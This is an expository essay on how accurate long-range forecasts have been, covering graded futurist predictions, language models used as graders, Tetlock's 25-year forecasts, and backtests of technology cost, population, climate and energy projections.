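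Partial credit also makes a large difference to scores. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*, about 80% of the dozens of predictions in H. G. Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations* were "at least partly" right. That figure is hard to compare with other scores without a separate figure for the predictions that were wholly right. About 24% of the verdicts on Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were "true" or "weakly true", but only 12% were "true".

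Luu averaged the verdicts on each statement. Only three of the 105 had an average closer to "true" than to "weakly true", so he put Kurzweil's accuracy at about 3%. But averaging pulls a statement's score towards the middle when graders disagree, which hides clear failures as well as clear successes. Only 32 statements (30%) had an average closest to "false", although 52% of the individual verdicts were "false". Luu is right that a prediction shouldn't count as a clear success when graders disagree about it, but he could have said the same about clear failures.

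He also called the totals meaningless because volunteers had skipped some statements. That complaint is fair for the 2009 grading, in which Luu found that only Armstrong and one other person had rated more than half of the statements. It is much weaker for the 2019 grading, in which 24 of the 34 volunteers rated every statement and supplied about four-fifths of the verdicts.

None of these scores accounts for how hard the predictions were. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong told volunteers to ignore how trivial a prediction was, so a forecast that people would breathe oxygen would have counted as true. The volunteers gave their highest rating to the prediction that the human underclass would still be an issue. The runner-up was a more impressive prediction that people would use almost unbreakable encryption, while databases somewhere would still record nearly everything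 they did.

Kurzweil's admirers say a low score is acceptable for someone who makes such bold predictions. Luu replies that this defense works only if the hits are bold too. Suppose one person makes 40 boring predictions and gets seven right, and another does the same but adds 22 wild ones, all wrong. The second person has a lower hit rate, 11% instead of 18%, but hasn't shown any more insight. Luu thinks Kurzweil is like the second person, because the hits Luu found were mostly dull, such as the prediction that the world economy would not collapse.

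Kurzweil's 86% isn't credible, since he judged his own work and decided most of the doubtful cases in his own favour. Luu's 7% is a fair estimate, but only of how often Kurzweil's predictions came true exactly as written. For the predictions about 2009, the volunteers' range of 30% to 42% seems the most reasonable estimate, although the easy predictions push it up.

### Language models as graders

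Grading old books is slow, and Arb's project took about eight person-weeks. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer of the forecasting organisation Sage tested whether a language model could do part of the work. Spicer gave OpenAI's models a newspaper article by Asimov and asked them to extract the predictions about technology and score each one the way Arb had.

An older model, GPT-4o, found from six to 17 predictions in the same article on different runs. The reasoning model o1 was steadier, finding 12 to 17. In the run that Spicer reports, the model found 15 predictions, covering ten of Arb's 14. Two of the four it missed were about birth rates, which Spicer suspects it didn't count as technology.

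The model gave seven of the ten matched predictions the same score as Arb. If both had scored at random, in the proportions Arb gave Asimov, they would have agreed on three or four. Seven is clearly better, but with only ten cases the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Spicer had also adjusted the instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, so the test wasn't blind. When the two disagreed, the model was usually harsher, and given Luu's complaints about Arb's grading, it may sometimes have been right.

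A much larger attempt followed in December 2025. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had been reading ten-year-old threads on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and mentally grading the comments. He tried one thread on ChatGPT, liked the result, and then had GPT-5.1 grade every front-page thread from December 2015, as he describes in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*. The project, *HN Time Capsule*, took 930 calls to the model and cost about $60.

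The model gave commenters letter grades, and the *Hall of Fame* ranks them by their average. The top commenter averages an A-minus over 25 grades. But many of the comments aren't forecasts. One A-plus went to someone who had "correctly emphasized" a security technique for web browsers. That showed good judgment, but the comment had no date, and strangers couldn't judge it true or false. Any ranking of so many people will also put some lucky ones near the top.

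The main problem here is that every futurist has had different graders and different rules. Automated grading could help, because one model could grade Asimov, Kaku and Kurzweil by the same rules, then again by stricter ones. People would need to check a random sample of its verdicts before relying on the scores. Automation would also save only part of the work, since Arb spent five of its eight weeks collecting the texts.

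### What a fair grading needs

A grader should choose the texts before reading them and grade every prediction in them. Otherwise the score depends on which predictions Wikipedia's editors found interesting or how far into a book the grader got. The grader also has to decide beforehand how to split a passage into separate predictions. For example, the rule could count the intelligent roads and the ordinary local roads as one prediction.

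The grader should then define the vague words before looking anything up. "Common" might mean that at least one household in ten has the thing. People could dispute any number, but setting one in advance would have stopped Kurzweil and his critics from each choosing a meaning after the fact. The grader should also put near misses in a separate category and publish the score with and without them.

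A prediction that misses its date should be graded again later, since it may still come true. In *Futurism’s Track Record*, Muehlhauser's impression is that past futurists were much better at predicting what would become feasible than when. Some of Kurzweil's defenders similarly claim that most of his predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019. If they are right, he is a useful guide to what is coming but a poor guide to dates, and a single score can't show that.

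Several people with no stake in the result should grade every prediction without knowing who made it. They should also publish their individual verdicts so that others can find mistakes. Arb did this and offered $5 for each cell that it corrected in its spreadsheet. Heinlein, for instance, predicted that a continent-wide radar network run by a "multiple electronic 'brain'" would control all aircraft. Arb marked this as right, partly because planes have autopilots, but changed its verdict to ambiguous after a reader objected that the prediction was simply wrong.

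The hardest part of grading is judging how difficult a prediction was, because anyone grading a prediction from 1999 already knows what happened next. The best evidence would be what other people expected at the time. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* remembered reading Kurzweil's book in high school when it came out and marking in the margins which predictions he agreed with. If he could find his copy, it would show how much better Kurzweil did than one teenager in 1999. For today's predictions, researchers can still run the kind of poll that Muehlhauser suggests as a baseline.

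## How quickly does accuracy fall as the horizon lengthens?

Graded collections of old predictions can't show how fast accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens, because the near and distant predictions were usually about different things. The forecasts that Fye and colleagues graded did much worse beyond ten years than within ten, but that could reflect which subjects people tried to forecast so far ahead. A better method is to ask the same people how likely the same events are within five, ten and 25 years, then compare their answers with what happens. Tetlock did this with small groups in 1988 and 1997, and the last of their 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

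### What Tetlock had found by 2005

Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) couldn't have proved that forecasting is useless beyond five years, though people often cite it as proof. Tetlock had asked experts about events up to 25 years away, but he told Muehlhauser that only a few of the ten-year forecasts, and none of the 25-year ones, had come due in time for the book. Its "long-term" results are mostly for three to five years, and its "short-term" results are for one or two.

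The experts were less accurate over the longer period, though how much less depended on the region, the moment in history and the subject. But when Muehlhauser checked the claim that their accuracy fell towards chance after five years, he found a smaller drop than he had assumed. Some of the longer-range questions were also hard for anyone, such as which party would control a country's legislature two elections later.

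Tetlock himself contributed to the misunderstanding. He and Gardner wrote in *Superforecasting* (2015), in a passage the Open Philanthropy review quotes, that there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", apart from lucky hits. But hardly anyone had tested such forecasts, so the lack of evidence didn't show that they were impossible. Tetlock and colleagues have since written that his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, "presented no data bearing directly on that controversy".

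Tetlock's best-known later research, the Good Judgment Project, is even less informative about long horizons because most of its forecasts looked only one to six months ahead. The project competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, and became famous for its superforecasters, people selected for their top accuracy in earlier rounds.

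The project's longest forecasts are some evidence that skill can last. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were roughly no better than chance at distinguishing what would happen from what wouldn't. Superforecasters were clearly better than chance, and about as good as they were 125 days before closing. Muehlhauser thinks this is at least compatible with their accuracy falling "fairly slowly" over longer periods, but a year is a short period to judge from.

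### The 25-year forecasts

In a 2024 paper, Tetlock and colleagues scored the long-range forecasts that 13 people had made in 1988 and 34 people had made in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power within five, ten and 25 years. The candidates included Pakistan, Iran, Sweden and "any sub-national actor". The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a region would secede or a border would move.

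India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists and India was on one, so five of the 42 questions with a 25-year horizon (12%) came true. Nine of the 40 border questions (23%) came true, including those on the secession of part of Sudan and the border between Russia and Ukraine.

Forecasters counted as experts if they said that they had worked or written on the subject. The others were well-educated people from the same groups. The baseline in this table always states the base rate, which nobody could have known beforehand:

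| Subject | Horizon | Share that changed | Brier score, baseline | Brier score, non-experts | Brier score, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
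| Borders | 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over all three horizons, the nuclear experts scored 0.034 and the non-experts 0.057. The two groups were about equally well calibrated, and nearly all the experts' advantage came from better discrimination. On borders, the experts scored 0.097 and the non-experts 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The forecasters' scores got worse with distance, but so did the baseline's, because more had changed after 25 years than after five. Between five and 25 years, the baseline's score worsened by 0.08 on both subjects. The border forecasters' score worsened by 0.09, and their lead shrank from a third of the baseline's score to about an eighth. The nuclear experts' score worsened by only 0.03. They had no lead at five years, but at 25 years their score was half the baseline's (lower is better).

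The nuclear experts' forecasts became more useful relative to the baseline as the horizon lengthened. Over 25 years, the experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to the rest, while the non-experts gave 52% and 13%. The five-year result is weak evidence because the event happened that soon for only one of the 42 questions (Pakistan, in the 1997 list).

Tetlock and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the scores for each subject. Error grew by 0.005 a year on borders and 0.002 a year on nuclear weapons, which makes the growth on borders 2.5 times as fast. Both figures are rounded to one significant digit, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.7, even before allowing for chance. They suggest that accuracy falls more slowly where experts start with an advantage. These results fit that idea, but two subjects are too few to establish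 a rule.

When the nuclear experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of proliferation, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the non-experts. They seem to have scored well because they knew which countries were likely to proliferate, not because they predicted proliferation everywhere. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces deterred them, that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers, and that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away". North Korea tested its first weapon nine years later.

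Tetlock and colleagues think a few questions might reproduce most of this judgment. Does the country have an active weapons programme? Does it believe its existence is threatened? Could allies reassure it, or could sanctions or aid persuade it to stop? The physics of building a bomb is also much better understood than the politics of border changes, which may be why knowing the subject helped forecasters predict nuclear proliferation but not border changes.

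The researchers also tested how much the result depended on the way history turned out by rescoring the forecasts against hypothetical outcomes. The experts' advantage grew slightly when Iran was counted as a nuclear power, and shrank slightly but remained when Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya were counted too. The border experts still had no advantage when Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan was counted as having seceded.

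Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy at every horizon, and most at 25 years. A more elaborate method, designed to combine different people's private knowledge, did best at five and ten years, but a simple average did slightly better at 25. The researchers think this is because specialized knowledge still matters over five or ten years, while disagreements about 25 years ahead are mostly random error, which averaging cancels out.

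### How risk adds up

Some of the difficulty of long horizons is arithmetic. If an event has a chance f of happening in each period, and the periods are independent, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T

Tetlock and colleagues use the example of a 1% chance of nuclear war each year. The chance of getting through a century without one is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%, so the chance of at least one war is 63.4%. Adding up the yearly risks gives 100%, which is too high, and averaging them gives 1%, which is far too low.

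The formula also shows how much a small error in the yearly risk can matter. A yearly risk of 0.5% makes the event about 39% likely within a century, and a yearly risk of 2% makes it 87% likely. Even 25 years without an event wouldn't settle which figure is right, because the chance of that is 88% at the lower risk and 60% at the higher one.

The researchers checked whether people's own forecasts followed the formula. If the risk stays constant, someone who gives an event a 20% chance within five years should give it 36% within ten years and 67% within 25. On average, people's forecasts were eight percentage points away from the formula's answers and ten points away from the answers simple addition would give. Most people who gave 10% or more for the shortest period raised their forecasts too little for longer ones. The nuclear experts came closest to the formula.

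Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people stay too close to their first number, though the researchers also consider the possibility that the risk wasn't constant. But raising a forecast slowly can be logical even if the risk is constant, because the forecaster may not know what that risk is. Suppose there is an even chance that a government is secretly committed to building a bomb, and that it has a 40% chance of succeeding in each five-year period if it is committed and no chance otherwise. The five-year forecast should be 20%, as before, but the 25-year forecast should be only 46%, because extra time makes no difference if the government has no programme. Some of the people who departed from the formula may therefore have been reasoning well.

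### The weaknesses of the 25-year study

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge faults in the study. Long-range questions were a sideline in the original research because few people expected to find any skill 25 years ahead. Only four nuclear experts took part in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and they identified themselves as experts. Participants spent roughly a minute on each country.

The forecasters also had to answer in multiples of 10%, from 0% to 100%, and round anything below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of all the forecasts were zero. This rounding barely affects the Brier scores, but it makes coherent forecasters look incoherent. Someone who saw a steady 4% risk in every five years would have had to answer 0% for five years, 10% for ten and 20% for 25. Those answers look incoherent because the compounding formula turns 0% for five years into 0% for any longer period.

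The choice of questions matters more. The researchers wanted to give forecasters "a sporting chance", and they concede that any predictability they found came from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". A Sceptic could say that the experts only had to read the news and rule out countries like Sweden and Brazil.

Tetlock and colleagues reply that the experts still did better when the comparison included only the three countries that went nuclear. That test is weak because it ignores false alarms. More convincingly, the experts kept their advantage when the researchers added countries that had seemed dangerous but never got the bomb, including Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya.

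Even so, the nuclear result depends on what happened in three countries, two of which tested their weapons within weeks of each other. The study still refutes the strongest form of Scepticism, that nobody can beat a decent baseline at 25 years on any subject. It can't show how many other subjects resemble nuclear weapons rather than borders.

The researchers propose that the two camps design the next study together. Each would nominate hard but fair questions for the other and say in advance which results would change its mind. Suppose the Sceptics think there is a 10% chance that experts will have a sizeable advantage beyond 25 years, and the Meliorists think there is a 50% chance. Someone who initially considered the two camps equally likely to be right should become 83% confident in the Meliorists if the advantage appeared. The drawback is that the results would take another 25 years.

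Tetlock and colleagues also extended their results by fitting curves to the scores at five, ten and 25 years. On these projections, the nuclear experts would still easily beat a constant forecast of 50% after a century, while the border forecasters would be no better than that soon after 50 years. (The 1997 group also forecast the chance of nuclear war within 50 and 100 years, which nobody can fully settle until 2097.)

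These projections deserve little weight. They are based on only three horizons, and their baseline of always saying 50% is very easy to beat when most things don't change. The researchers also chose a curve that rises towards a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, even though a forecaster who knew nothing about the distant future could score 0.25 by answering 50% every time.

### Why forecasting websites seem to show the opposite

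Forecasting websites have far more data than Tetlock did, although most of it covers shorter periods. In *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, Dillon (2021) analysed 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, a site where anyone can post a prediction and record how it turned out. The distant forecasts had the best scores:

| Time until the outcome | Forecasts | Brier score | Expected score if perfectly calibrated |
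|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1 to 3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3 to 5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

The last column suggests that scores improved with distance because people had asked easier questions about the distant future, not because they saw it more clearly. A perfectly calibrated person's expected score falls as their forecasts move closer to 0% or 100%. Such a person can expect 0.16 if they always say 80% or 20%, and 0.09 if they always say 90% or 10%. The gap between the actual and expected scores hardly changed with distance, staying between 0.022 and 0.024, so the better scores came from more confident forecasts.

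Dillon suspects an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose a forecaster's Brier score worsens from 0.02 at one year to 0.05 at ten years on easy questions, and from 0.20 to 0.25 on hard ones. If 90% of her one-year questions are hard but only 20% of her ten-year questions are, her average score improves from 0.18 at one year to 0.09 at ten, even though she does worse at ten years on both kinds of question.

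Despite the better scores, PredictionBook users overestimated how likely things were to happen, especially far ahead. According to lines Dillon fitted to the data, events they gave a 60% chance happened about 55% of the time when less than a year away, but about 41% of the time when more than five years away. Dillon thinks people may neglect base rates and be reluctant to give a low probability to a plausible story that has years to come true. The questions were mostly of the form "Will X happen?", so this reluctance would push forecasts too high.

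Dillon found a similar bias on Metaculus, a stricter site that writes out in advance how it will settle each question. But Metaculus only started in 2015, so its record was too short to show much about long horizons. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* counted only eight questions with a scorable forecast made five years before the outcome.

One solution is to compare early and late forecasts on the same question, so that differences in difficulty between questions don't distort the result. Even this can mislead when the question has a deadline, as a commenter on Muehlhauser's post showed with the example of an earthquake. Suppose a region has a 50% chance of a large earthquake in the coming year, spread evenly over the months, and nobody can predict it more precisely. A forecaster who starts at 50% has an expected Brier score of 0.25. After 11 months, either the earthquake has happened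 and she says 100%, or one month remains and she says about 6%. Her expected score is now 0.03. It has improved because most of the year has already passed, even though she is no better at predicting earthquakes.

It would be fairer to compare windows of equal length, such as the chance of an earthquake next month and the chance of one in the same month five years from now. But however the questions are worded, accuracy won't fall at a single rate. Another commenter, who had spent years trading in prediction markets, pointed out that at any horizon, forecasts of whether the Sun will exist would be excellent and forecasts of coin tosses would be useless. Any average depends on the mix of questions.

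### Forecasting the effects of an action

Many decisions depend more on what difference an action will make than on what the world will be like. David Rhys Bernard of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, studied how the accuracy of forecasts of an action's effects changes over one to 20 years. He used eight randomised trials of aid programmes in poor countries, including cash grants in Uganda and deworming in Kenya. Each trial had followed people for at least five years, so he could compare forecasts of the long-run effect with the measured effect.

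The forecasts came from a statistical method rather than human judgment. The method uses records of a separate group of people, covering both their early and later lives, to estimate how early results predict later ones. It then applies that pattern to the trial's early results. For example, using two years of data on dewormed children to estimate the effect on their incomes after ten years would be an eight-year forecast. Using six years of data would make it a four-year forecast. Bernard could therefore compare long and short forecasts of the same outcome.

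He measured effects in standard deviations, which makes income and height comparable. After he corrected for a general tendency to underestimate the benefits, the average squared error grew by only 0.0009 a year. At that rate, it would take over two centuries to reach 0.2. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.0013 to 0.0031, so the true rate could be zero, or more than three times the estimate. If he had not compared forecasts of the same outcome, his estimate would have been 0.0026 a year. Mixing different questions exaggerated the decline in accuracy here, whereas on PredictionBook it made accuracy seem to improve.

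This slow decline probably doesn't carry over to forecasts about the world in general. A trial compares people who received help with similar people who didn't. A recession or a war may hurt both groups, and much of its effect then disappears when researchers subtract one group's results from the other's. Someone forecasting a country's average income can't remove the effects of such events this way. Researchers may also be more likely to keep following a trial whose early results were strong, and Bernard warns that this could make long-run effects look easier to predict than they are.

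He then asked how much a forecast of a programme's benefit in some future year should change our minds. He assumed that before seeing the forecast, we would expect no effect, give or take some uncertainty. The weight to put on the forecast is

prior variance / (prior variance + forecast error)

where the prior variance measures how widely the effects of such programmes vary. Bernard took it to be 0.054, from the trials. If the forecast error grows by 0.0009 a year, the forecast deserves about three quarters of the weight after 20 years and half after about 60. By his calculation, it deserves 10% after 561 years and 1% after 6,168.

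The 561-year figure is a very rough estimate that depends on how error grows over time. If error grows faster as time passes, the weight could fall to 10% after 68 years, and if it grows more slowly, after 13,276 years. Bernard chose these two alternatives himself because 20 years of data can't show which is closer to the truth.

Bernard returned to the subject with the economist Eva Vivalt in a 2025 book chapter, *What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?* According to *When Decay Meets Stakes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, they argue that short-range forecasting can be informative but becomes fragile when circumstances change. Vivalt similarly found in earlier research that the effects of aid programmes vary a lot between settings, so success in one place is a limited guide to success in another. The distant future differs from the present even more than countries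 differ from each other today.

The rate of decline matters most to people who think we should choose our actions mainly for their effects on the very distant future. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* examines the objection that those effects may be so hard to predict that we should base our choices on nearer ones, however large the distant ones are. The essay on the forum illustrates this with a simple model in which the reliability of forecasts falls by about 5% a year. If the amount at stake grows in proportion to the number of years ahead, the effects that deserve most attention are 20 years away, or 40 if it grows with the square of the number of years.

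That model assumes that reliability falls by the same percentage every year, whereas under Bernard's formula the percentage shrinks over time. Suppose two forecasters, one following each pattern, both make predictions that deserve three quarters of the weight after 20 years. Their results over those 20 years would look almost the same. After 1,000 years, though, predictions that follow Bernard's formula still deserve nearly 6%, while the others deserve less than one part in a million.

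## Which quantities can be projected for decades?

Bernard could study forecasts of up to 20 years without waiting for the results because his trials had already ended. Researchers can test any forecasting method this way if it is written down as a fixed procedure. They pick a past year, say 1980, and give the method only data available then. They compare its forecasts for 1990 and 2000 with what happened, then repeat the process from 1981. This is called a backtest, and it can score thousands of a method's long-range forecasts in an afternoon.

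Human forecasters can't take the same test, because nobody can forget what has happened since 1980. Hindsight can also bias a backtest of a formula. If a researcher tries 50 formulas on the past and publishes the one that did best, its record will look better than its future performance.

### Technology costs

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, backtested a simple forecasting method on the costs of technologies ranging from transistors to beer. The method assumes that a cost will keep changing at its past average yearly percentage rate. It generalizes Moore's law, which originally described the growing number of transistors on a chip. Farmer and Lafond also worked out how large the forecast errors should be.

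They use the logarithm of the cost, so that a fall from $100 to $90 counts the same as a fall from $10 to $9. Each year,

log cost = last year's log cost + μ + a random shock

where μ, the drift, is the average yearly change and K is the standard deviation of the shocks. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. After a bad year, the cost doesn't return to its old trend line. The next year starts from wherever the cost has ended up.

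A forecast for τ years ahead, based on the last m yearly changes, can go wrong in two ways. The shocks pile up, and the forecaster may have misjudged the drift, an error that grows with every year of the forecast. Together these give

variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from the shocks and the τ²/m term from misjudging the drift. The two are equal when τ = m, so when a forecast extends further ahead than the data go back, misjudging the drift is a bigger concern than new shocks.

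For solar panels K is 0.15. The formula then gives these typical errors (one standard deviation):

| Years ahead | With 33 years of data | With 5 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factor of 1.16 | Factor of 1.18 |
| 5 | Factor of 1.43 | Factor of 1.61 |
| 10 | Factor of 1.72 | Factor of 2.27 |
| 20 | Factor of 2.34 | Factor of 4.48 |

The true errors with five years of data would be larger still, because K itself is hard to estimate from so few years.

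In Farmer and Lafond's backtest, the average squared error was about twice what this formula predicted. One reason is that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, so the shocks partly reinforce each other. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter, θ, to account for this and set it to 0.63. For a 20-year forecast of solar panel prices, this adjustment raises the typical error from a factor of 2.3 to a factor of 3.2.

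Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, and the price had been falling by about 10% a year. If that continued for twenty years, the price in 2033 would be 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 20), or about $0.11 in 2013 dollars. The 95% range extends two standard deviations, a factor of ten, in either direction, from about $0.01 to $1.12.

That range is very wide but still useful. Farmer and Lafond estimated only about a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. They also compared solar with a hypothetical technology that cost a third as much in 2013 and stayed at that price on average. Under their forecast, solar would have an even chance of being cheaper after about 11 years.

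The backtest covered 53 technologies and 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each using only the five latest yearly changes. With θ at 0.63, the predicted errors closely matched the actual errors at almost every horizon. Costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast at the longest horizons, though the difference could be chance for horizons of up to 11 years.

Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it fitted these same errors, so the match is partly a result of that choice. The average of the values they had estimated for individual technologies was only 0.25, which fitted the errors poorly. Still, the match was not guaranteed, because a single value had to fit the errors at 20 different horizons.

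The total number of forecasts overstates the evidence at 20 years. Judging by the lengths of the records in the paper, only nine technologies had enough data for a 20-year forecast, and 54 of the 121 such forecasts were about the cost of milk in the United States. However, Farmer and Lafond checked that their results held when they weighted every technology equally or removed half of them at random.

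The test of this method also relied on some hindsight. The researchers started with 66 technologies but dropped 13, including nuclear power, whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster in the past couldn't have known which ones to drop. A technology that got cheaper for ten years and then returned to its old price could have been excluded, so the method probably looks somewhat better than it is. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) report in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that most technologies don't get cheaper at all.

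### Trend lines against experts

Way and colleagues forecast energy costs with Wright's law, which relates cost to the total amount produced instead of to time. Each doubling of the total number of solar panels ever made cuts their cost by the same percentage. They compared past costs with 2,905 projections by nine teams whose models help governments plan climate policy. The average projection was that solar systems would get 2.6% cheaper each year between 2010 and 2020, and no projection was above 6%. Costs actually fell 15% a year, or about 80% over the decade, compared with 23% in the average projection.

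Many of these models also used Wright's law, but the modellers added limits on how fast people could install solar panels and floors below which the cost could not fall. Actual costs have repeatedly fallen below those floors. Modellers don't intend such projections as forecasts, but anyone who used them that way would have greatly overestimated the cost of solar power. In 2025, *Clean technology cost projections* still described many projections as too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

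A weakness of Wright's law is that a forecaster needs to know how much the world will produce. When Way and colleagues tested it on past data for solar, wind and batteries, they used the production figures for later years, which nobody had at the time. Those figures are hard to forecast, and *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* calls the growth of small-scale technologies like solar panels and heat pumps particularly hard to project. Even with this extra information, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate in the backtests of *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) than Moore's law, which needs only the date.

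In one comparison, experts predicted costs less well than models based on these two laws, even though experts know about new designs and policies that aren't yet in the data. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues compared experts' forecasts of the 2019 costs of six energy technologies with forecasts from four statistical models. The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often, partly because the experts' ranges were generally narrower. The models' middle estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies. Both experts and models expected too little progress in five of the six, probably because government policies and changing markets sped it up.

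The longest of these forecasts looked only ten years ahead. Solar and wind costs fell for some of the same reasons, so the six technologies are not six independent tests. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* warns against concluding that models usually beat experts. For a brand-new technology, experts may be the only source available.

Experts may do better when they judge a technology's characteristics instead of predicting its costs directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts judge how complex a technology is and how much each installation needs customising. Researchers then look up how quickly similar technologies became cheaper. In tests on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs. This is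 encouraging, but the test was easy because it covered only three technologies, all with known histories.

A range can also be too narrow because it assumes that the model is right. *The structure of technological learning* examines electrolysers, machines that use electricity to split water and make hydrogen. Their projected costs depend on whether manufacturers in China learn from those in Germany, and whether different designs share improvements. Reasonable assumptions about these give very different future costs, even with the same rate of learning.

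### World population

The United Nations has published population projections since the 1950s, and its world totals are among the best long-range forecasts on record. In 1958 it projected 6.28 billion people for 2000. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) compared this with an estimate of 6.06 billion, which makes the projection 3.6% too high after 42 years. The 1968 projection was 7% too high, and the others the council checked were all within 4%.

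Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) found that most projections since 1968 were within 1% or 2% and none missed by more than 5%. Its assessment of the 1968 projection probably differs from the council's because the UN keeps revising its estimates of past populations. The 1958 projection may have succeeded partly by luck, since Our World in Data notes that projections from the 1950s were often off by more than 10%.

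World population is easier to project than it looks because most people alive today will still be alive in thirty years, so a demographer mainly has to forecast the births and deaths that will change the total. Countries' errors also partly cancel when they are added together. The National Research Council found that projections for individual countries were off by an average of under 5% after five years but 17% after thirty. According to the demographer Rodolfo Bulatao, half the error in a typical world projection comes from six countries, often including China, India, Nigeria and the United States.

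Errors in population projections are largest for people who haven't been born yet and people who are very old. In 15-year projections for Europe and North America, the UN expected 12% too many children under five and 12% too few people aged 80 or over. Its projections for people of working age were usually within 2%. A government planning nursing homes would therefore have had a much worse forecast than one planning for the size of the workforce.

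Projections for 2100 depend mostly on people whose parents aren't born yet, and they are less stable. In 2019 the UN projected that the population would be 10.9 billion in 2100 and still growing. Three years later it projected a peak of about 10.4 billion in the mid-2080s, followed by a decline. Keilman (1998) complained in *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?* that population forecasters rarely say how accurate they expect to be. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a change of half a billion is a surprise.

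### Global warming

A climate projection can be inaccurate because its physics is wrong or because people emit more or less than it assumed. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) tried to separate these errors. It compared each of 17 projections published from 1970 onwards with the temperatures of the following 16 to 40 years.

Ten of the 17 model projections were consistent with the warming that occurred, while four projected too much and three too little. The researchers then compared how much warming each model produced for a given amount of forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. On this test, which removes most of the effect of wrong assumptions about emissions, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations.

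The best-known example is a 1988 projection by the NASA scientist James Hansen and colleagues. Their middle scenario, which they considered perhaps the most plausible, overestimated warming by about 54%. Part of the error came from forcing, which grew 27% faster in the scenario than in reality, mostly because the team expected too much methane and too many halocarbons, a family of industrial gases. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 1.21, so the error due to the physics was roughly 21%, which is within the uncertainty of the measurements.

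The improvement from ten to 14 slightly overstates how good the physics was, because scientists know past forcing less precisely than past temperatures, which makes it easier for a model to count as "consistent" on the physics test. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no warming. The average was 0.69 on both tests. Correcting for emissions raised some scores and lowered others, because a few early projections had been right partly by accident. A 1970 projection scored 0.91 for temperature but only 0.41 for the physics. Its model was too sensitive because it ignored the time oceans take to warm up, but it also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which helped offset that error in the temperature projection.

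Even so, these are good results for models that were often very crude. In the early 1970s, scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, so extending the recent trend would not have produced these projections.

### Energy demand

American energy forecasters in the same period had plenty of data and a trend that had held for decades, and they did terribly. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, compared old forecasts with the 103 exajoules of energy that the United States used in 2000 (an exajoule is a billion billion joules):

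| Forecast made | By | Forecast for 2000 (exajoules) | Too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Resources for the Future, a research institute | 141 | 37% |
| Shortly before the 1973 oil embargo | US government | 201 | 95% |
| 1975 | One of the same government forecasters | 172 | 67% |
| 1979 | Two economists with a statistical model | 168 | 63% |

Before 1973, energy use rose in step with the size of the economy, and the government's forecasters assumed that it would keep growing by 3.6% a year. Then Arab oil producers cut off supplies to the United States. Prices jumped, people found ways to do the same things with less energy, and energy use no longer kept pace with the growing economy.

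This is a structural break, a lasting change in the relationship that a forecast relies on. A backtest in 1972 would have made the link between energy and the economy look very reliable, because the data contained no event like the embargo.

Higher prices are only part of the explanation. The 1979 forecasters knew about the embargo and predicted energy prices in 2000 roughly correctly, but they overestimated demand by 63%. Their model couldn't represent how expensive energy leads people to invent more efficient machines, which stay in use after prices fall.

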